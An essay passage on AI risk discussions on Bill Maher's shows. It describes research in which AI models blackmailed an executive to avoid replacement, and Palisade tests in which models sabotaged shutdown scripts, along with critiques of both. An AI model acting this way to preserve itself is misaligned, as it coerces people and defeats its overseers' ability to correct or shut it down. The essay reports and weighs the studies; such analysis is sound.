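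"This has been in every movie since I was a teenager!" Maher replied. He responded as if the claim were true, and nothing in InsideHook's account suggests that he asked what the tests involved.

#### The blackmail experiment

Harris was almost certainly describing Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, which Aengus Lynch and colleagues had published six weeks earlier. The fullest account of his remarks on the tests is Caesi Bevis's *Interested in AI?* (2025), a viewer's notes in an online group for salespeople. Bevis wrote that researchers showed the models company letters about a plan to disable them, and that the top five "almost always" acted to prevent it. Harris gave a clearer version on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* in November 2025, in a passage that appears in transcripts from The Singju Post and Cockatoo. In that version, a model reads in a company's email that another model will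 replace it and that an executive is having an affair, and it blackmails the executive.

Lynch and colleagues simulated that situation. They gave a model a goal and control of email at an invented company. The model read messages showing that the company was changing direction, that an executive intended to shut the model down that afternoon, and that he was hiding an affair. Nobody told it to use the affair. The researchers ran the scenario 100 times with each model and counted how often it threatened to expose the affair.

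| Model | Developer | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |

Shortform's *Escaping an Anti-Human Future*, a summary of a 2026 podcast in which Harris talked to Sam Harris, distorts these figures by attributing extortion strategies to "79-96% of major AI models." The percentages are shares of runs, not of models. Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models, and some resorted to blackmail much less often than these five. OpenAI's o3 did so in 9% of runs and its o4-mini in 1%, in a version of the test that the researchers had adapted for them.

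The usual objection is that the scenario was contrived. The model found a threat, a secret and a deadline in a handful of emails, and there was almost nothing else it could do with them. A person reading the same emails in a novel would guess what was coming. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute made a broader criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared this field to 1970s studies that claimed to have taught apes language, and argued that researchers relied too much on striking anecdotes and were too quick to attribute human motives to the models.

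Lynch and colleagues conceded much of this. They wrote that they had deliberately closed off the harmless options and placed the important facts unusually close together, and that they knew of no such case in real use. They argued that stress tests are meant to find failures before they matter, and that companies will probably give future systems this kind of access to their email. They also ran a version with no threat of replacement and no conflict over goals, and the blackmail almost entirely disappeared. So the models were reacting to the threat or the conflict, not just to a compromising secret.

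Another result suggests that the models were not merely responding to an obviously contrived plot. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. If the plot's contrivance explained the behaviour, one would expect more blackmail when the model had recognised it. However, what a model writes about its beliefs may not be accurate.

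#### Shutdown and self-preservation

In Bevis's notes, the models also write hidden code to stop anyone from disabling them, which doesn't happen in the blackmail scenario. Bevis may have misheard, or Harris may have mentioned an experiment by Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI for dangerous abilities. In May 2025 Palisade gave models maths problems and warned them that a script would shut the computer down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs, even though Palisade had instructed it to allow the shutdown.

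Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind offered a more mundane explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The model had instructions both to finish the problems and to permit the shutdown, and it may have prioritized the wrong one. When they stated plainly that the shutdown came first, the sabotage stopped. Palisade then tried clearer instructions on more models and reported in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025) that several still interfered with the shutdown some of the time.

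A model doesn't need to fear death to disable a shutdown script so that it can finish a task. This makes "self-preservation" a less apt term, but doesn't necessarily reduce the danger. According to an old argument in AI safety, a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal afterwards. This is the best case for Harris's phrase about "the nature of AI itself", and it applies whether the goal is solving a maths problem or dominating the world. But the tendency seen in the experiments varies greatly with the model and the instructions, and "nature" suggests something more fixed.

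Harris's own organisation was more careful two weeks later. Center for Humane Technology's *“Rogue AI” Used to be a Science Fiction Trope. Not Anymore* (2025) introduces a podcast episode with the claim that every leading system will deceive or coerce its operators "in certain scenarios", a qualification the television version lacked. It also acknowledges that nobody knows why the models do this. Maher's films could be part of the explanation, since models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about computers that refuse to be turned off.

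The two men then discussed people's dependence on chatbots. Maher feared "that some people's brains will atrophy". According to Bevis, Harris described chatbots that answer "great idea" to almost anything, and warned that such encouragement had contributed to suicides. Maher delivered his monologue about flattering chatbots a week later. He may already have been planning it, but the interview is a more likely source for the subject than the survey about marrying an AI. Press accounts of the monologue did not mention the suicides.

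#### The race with China

Maher and Harris also discussed competition between the United States and China. The standard reply to anyone who wants to slow AI down is that China will get there first if America stops. Harris answered that the country with the most advanced technology won't necessarily come out ahead, and that what matters is "who's better at governing the technology". In other interviews he has used the example of social media. The United States beat China to it, but he thinks this left Americans more divided and distracted.

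The example works for harms that a country does to itself but is less convincing for weapons. If Chinese AI could disable American defences, careful regulation of chatbots at home would not help, and a government that believes this will accept a good deal of domestic damage to stay ahead.

The argument depends on Harris's claim about uncontrollability. If whoever builds the most powerful AI can control it, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, and good governance is optional. But if the winner would lose control of it, each country does better by holding back, provided it can trust the other to do the same. The dispute about China is therefore largely a dispute about the experiments. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), an interview from October 2026, Harris said the race will change once the rivals fear a disaster for everyone more than they fear losing to each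 other.

This is also the logic of mutually assured destruction, which Maher had told Kurzweil was missing. Shared fear alone would not be enough, because each government would still need a way to check that the other had stopped. The United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile silos from satellites, but a data centre looks the same from above whether it is training a dangerous model or serving videos.

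### Harris's return in March 2026

Harris returned on 20 March 2026 to promote *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a Daniel Roher documentary featuring Harris. InsideHook's *Bill Maher Discussed AI and the "Anti-Human Future"* calls the conversation alarming. This time Harris talked more about wealth and power. He described an economy in which five companies hold all the wealth, and explained the "intelligence curse", the idea that governments that get their money from AI will stop investing in people, much as some oil states neglect their citizens. He and Maher also discussed the war-game research. Nobody in the audience was comfortable with where AI was heading when the two men asked.

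Harris asked for wider public understanding of AI, much more regulation, and international limits on certain kinds of AI. Four weeks later, Maher called for shutting down AI entirely.

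## Political panels, Overtime and Club Random

Politicians and commentators on *Real Time* mostly agreed that AI was dangerous and soon moved on to the rest of the week's news. Seven exchanges from 2023 to 2025 are documented well enough to compare, and none of them split Republicans from Democrats.

| Date | Guests | Who raised AI | Danger | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2023 | Kristen Soltis Anderson, Paul Begala | Maher | Deepfakes | Savvier viewers |
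| 17 March 2023 (Overtime) | Andrew Yang, Elissa Slotkin, Noa Tishby | A viewer | Job losses | None |
| 24 March 2023 (Overtime) | Scott Galloway, Annie Lowrey, David Sedaris | A viewer | Partisan chatbots | None |
| 15 March 2024 | Nancy Mace, Ro Khanna | Maher | An arms race | None |
| 27 September 2024 | Yuval Noah Harari, Ian Bremmer | Maher | AI that acts by itself | A US-China agreement |
| 9 May 2025 | Mike Lawler, Donna Brazile | Probably Maher | Hallucinations, robots | Regulation, unplugging |
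| 6 June 2025 | Jonah Goldberg, Stephanie Ruhle | Unclear | Job losses | Guardrails |

### AI as a political weapon

On 10 February 2023 Maher told the panel that deepfakes had "scared the shit out of" him. Anderson, a Republican pollster, thought fake video was only half the problem. According to InsideHook's *Bill Maher Took On Dating Apps and Deepfakes on “Real Time”* (2023), she described someone faking a speech and then having AI write authentic-looking articles about it. Begala, a Democratic strategist, wanted viewers to be "savvier".

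Anderson's scenario is harder to defend against. Careful viewers usually check a suspicious video by searching for other reports of the speech, but if AI has written a dozen of them, the fake will seem real. Begala's advice works better on crude fakes, but people who learn to distrust video may also dismiss genuine recordings, and a politician caught on tape can say the tape is fake.

In January 2024 thousands of New Hampshire voters got a phone call that imitated Joe Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Savvy voters reported the calls, but it took investigators to trace them to a political consultant, whom the Federal Communications Commission fined $6 million. InsideHook does not report that either Begala or Anderson asked for a law.

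Six weeks after the deepfake discussion, an Overtime viewer asked whether AI would become a political weapon, citing a group of conservatives who wanted to build their own chatbot to combat liberal bias. Maher said, "I think it already is." He had read that the existing chatbot was "a little woke", and he predicted a liberal chatbot and a conservative one. According to the CNN (2023) transcript, Galloway, a marketing professor at New York University, replied that technology companies lean neither left nor right but "lean green". He added that conservative commentators usually produce seven of the ten most viral pieces of content each day.

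That is evidence about social media feeds, which promote whatever people click on. A chatbot's slant comes from the text it learns from and from the people who rate its answers, so a company could build a biased one without meaning to. Galloway's point about money supports Maher's prediction, because a company that only wants profit will sell conservatives a conservative chatbot if they will buy it. Musk, who had complained that ChatGPT was too politically correct, announced a rival within four weeks.

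The best criticism of the idea had come from Anderson, in Overtime on the night of the deepfake panel. Speaking about universities, she complained that conservatives respond to every liberal excess by wanting their own version of the institution, such as a conservative Wikipedia or Twitter. "It's just silly," she said, according to CNN's transcript. She would rather they improved the existing institutions from within.

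### Jobs and the executives' predictions

On 17 March 2023, three days after OpenAI released GPT-4, a viewer asked whether there was any benefit in making ChatGPT more advanced. Maher joked that its makers had taken something creepy and made it "even creepier". Andrew Yang, who had run for president in 2020 on a promise to pay every American adult $1,000 a month, said friends who ran companies were telling him privately that they would let 40% of their staff go. He said that 44% of American jobs consist of repetitive manual or mental work, and that the mental work might go first. He gave the example of the two million Americans he said work in call centres for $17 an hour.

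Slotkin, then a Democratic congresswoman from Michigan, answered that employers could not fill the jobs they already had. She was right about the spring of 2023, when the United States had more than nine million vacancies and fewer than six million unemployed people. But a shortage of nurses does not help a call-centre worker who isn't qualified in nursing, and vacancies in one year are weak evidence about the next ten. Yang's evidence was also weak, because employers who say privately that they will cut 40% of their staff have not yet done it and may find that the software makes too many mistakes.

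Yang agreed with Slotkin that both things were happening at once, and asked how long the call-centre jobs would last. Maher replied, "I don't know. You're the expert," according to CNN's transcript, and then read out a question about a dress at the Oscars. Nobody had suggested a remedy, and Yang did not mention his proposed monthly payment.

The panel discussed jobs again on 6 June 2025. Nine days earlier, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. According to InsideHook, Goldberg, a conservative writer who co-founded *The Dispatch*, argued that the heads of AI companies promote the technology out of self-interest and may not be accurate.

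This is a good reason to be wary of the executives' forecasts, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Predicting that software will soon do the work of junior staff promotes the software to employers and helps a company that needs to raise billions of dollars. But executives also have a motive to play down job losses, which could bring new taxes and regulation. The objection also doesn't refute warnings from people with less to sell, such as Hinton, who gave up his job at Google before he began warning about extinction.

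Goldberg told Maher that AI would not replace him. "I'm not typical," Maher replied. He was right, because his audience tunes in for him in particular and would not get the same thing from a copy. His writers are more at risk, as they had argued during their strike. Maher thought that night that AI could already write jokes, but not good ones.

Goldberg, Maher and Ruhle, a presenter on MSNBC, disagreed about how AI would affect employment but all wanted guardrails. InsideHook does not report what any of them meant by "guardrails", which can cover anything from a warning label to a ban. The panel also discussed that summer's budget bill. The version the House had passed on 22 May would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, but nothing in InsideHook's recap suggests that anyone raised this provision.

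### Hallucinations, regulation and the plug

Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, voted for the budget bill thirteen days after calling for more regulation of AI on Maher's panel.

After Maher mentioned that chatbots were hallucinating more often, Lawler said the television presenter Chris Cuomo had once wished him a happy Hanukkah, because Cuomo had asked ChatGPT whether Lawler was Jewish and it said yes. Lawler is Catholic, as InsideHook's *“Real Time With Bill Maher” Covered AI Hallucinations and Robot Uprisings* points out.

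Maher was probably thinking of figures that OpenAI had published in April. On a test of questions about public figures, its new model o3 gave false answers 33% of the time, about twice as often as its predecessor o1. Lawler's story involves the same kind of mistake. A chatbot produces a likely answer, and it may have based this one on the large Jewish community in his district or his support for Israel. The mistake did no harm, but a professional journalist missed it because a hallucination reads like a correct answer, and a patient asking about a drug dose has the same difficulty telling them apart.

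InsideHook does not say what kind of regulation Lawler wanted. His vote for the bill on 22 May is awkward for him but weak evidence that he opposed state AI laws, because the bill ran to more than a thousand pages and dealt mainly with taxes and spending. Marjorie Taylor Greene, another Republican who voted for it, said later that she had not known the AI clause was there. When senators voted on that clause alone, they removed it by 99 to 1. The agreement between parties on Maher's panels was therefore sincere, at least about keeping the states' power to regulate AI.

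Lawler has also sponsored the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the government restrict foreign rivals' online use of American AI chips they are not allowed to buy. The bill is a form of regulation, but it is aimed at China and would not address chatbot errors such as getting a congressman's religion wrong.

Maher said that the robots were "going to fight back", but also that "We can still unplug them." It isn't clear from the recap whether he meant the second remark as reassurance or as a warning that unplugging them would not always be possible.

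Unplugging is a sound plan for a single robot, but a large AI model may run on thousands of computers in several countries, and if its developer has let people download it, nobody knows where all the copies are. Somebody also has to notice the danger in time and be willing to accept the disruption of a shutdown, which grows as hospitals and banks come to depend on the system. Twelve weeks later, Harris told Maher about models that resisted being replaced. By April 2026, Maher wanted to shut down the whole industry.

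### The arms race

Maher had sounded more worried in March 2024, when Mace, a Republican, and Khanna, a Democrat, appeared two days after a House vote on TikTok. Both had voted against the bill, which would force the app's Chinese owner to sell it or face a ban. Khanna said they agreed on free speech, and he wanted a law to protect people's data. "I'm so much more concerned about AI," Maher said (InsideHook, *Bill Maher and Guests Addressed TikTok Bans, Partisan Divides and AI*, 2024). He compared it to an arms race in which "we're the guinea pigs".

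Those are two separate complaints. Competitors in an arms race need an agreement because none of them can safely stop alone. People used as guinea pigs need the product tested before they get it, which one government can require by itself. Khanna represents part of Silicon Valley and would have been a good person to ask about either complaint, but the recap contains no answer from him or Mace.

Six months later, Harari and Bremmer discussed the idea of an agreement. Maher first mentioned a warning about AI that Biden had given the United Nations that week. Harari, a historian who was promoting his book *Nexus*, said that AI is "not a tool, it's an agent", because it can make its own decisions, while a printing press cannot decide what to print and a bomb cannot choose its target. Bremmer, who runs the political consultancy Eurasia Group, said the United States and China needed to discuss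 "AI arms control agreements" soon, according to InsideHook's *This Week's “Real Time With Bill Maher” Covered the Local and the Global*.

If Harari is right, Bremmer's treaty would be harder to write than those on nuclear weapons. A nuclear treaty only has to bind the people in charge, because a missile stays in its silo until someone launches it. A treaty on AI would also have to limit what the systems may do on their own. Seven weeks after the broadcast, Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement covers one especially dangerous use of AI but doesn't restrict what AI either country can build.

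The three men disagreed most that night about the United Nations. Maher called it a "joke" but did not want to abolish it, and his guests defended it. Any international limit on AI would need an institution to supervise it, and Maher did not suggest a better one than the UN.

### Missed chances

Whether AI came up in Overtime depended on which questions viewers sent in and which were chosen. Maher said on 3 February 2023 that he did not know the questions before he read them out, according to CNN's transcript. Of eight Overtime segments between that date and 14 April, only the two already described included a question about AI. In the 31 March segment, from the first episode after the pause letter, the guests discussed New Hampshire's primary, the Canadian border and Gwyneth Paltrow's skiing accident, according to CNN's transcript.

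Four weeks later, viewers might have questioned Musk on Overtime, but he left before it began. Maher said Musk "had to go and save the world", according to Mediaite's *‘Elon Had To Go And Save The World!’*, and the remaining guests talked about Ukraine. In August 2025, Maher interviewed Harris and then moved to a panel with Jason Crow, a Democratic congressman. InsideHook reports Crow's views on Gaza and on recruiting candidates, but nothing he said about AI.

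### *Club Random*

Maher was blunter about his fear of AI on his podcast in 2026, telling the actress Lisa Kudrow that he was "more scared of it than anything", including Trump and nuclear weapons. They spoke about two weeks after his April monologue, judging by a remark in TheWrap's *Bill Maher Explains His Fears Surrounding AI*. In the third season of her series *The Comeback*, Kudrow had just played the star of a sitcom written by AI.

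Maher expected AI to cure him of a fatal disease one year and destroy the world the next, "because, in their computation, we are the problem". This is the plot of many films, and it makes the danger sound less plausible than it is. An AI system could harm people because they were in the way of some other goal, without ever concluding that they were the problem.

This time he credited the extinction estimate to Hinton and gave the full range. He had used similar reasoning in Overtime on 10 March 2023 about experiments that make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. He compared the experiments to nuclear power, which some people reject because of a "one in a thousand chance" of disaster, and said that deliberately creating such a virus "seems crazy", according to CNN's transcript. Someone who finds a one-in-a-thousand risk unacceptable should be far more alarmed by 10%, the bottom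 of Hinton's range.

Kudrow agreed that people had built something they did not understand well enough to put guardrails on, but replied that AI could remain a tool under human supervision. When Maher quoted Musk's fears as well, she asked, "But what are you going to do?" Harari would say that AI has already stopped being a tool. Human supervision also depends on companies wanting to keep the supervisors, and much of the commercial appeal of AI agents is that they need less supervision than a person does.

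The musician will.i.am, who teaches a course on AI agents at Arizona State University, was more hopeful in the episode of 18 May. According to the episode notes on Apple Podcasts, he challenged Maher's fears but admitted that the next decade could be chaotic if people do not become more humane.

The notes for the episodes of 27 April, 11 May and 25 May 2026 include an advertisement for Anthropic's chatbot, "Try Claude for free". The first appeared ten days after Maher called for AI to be shut down.
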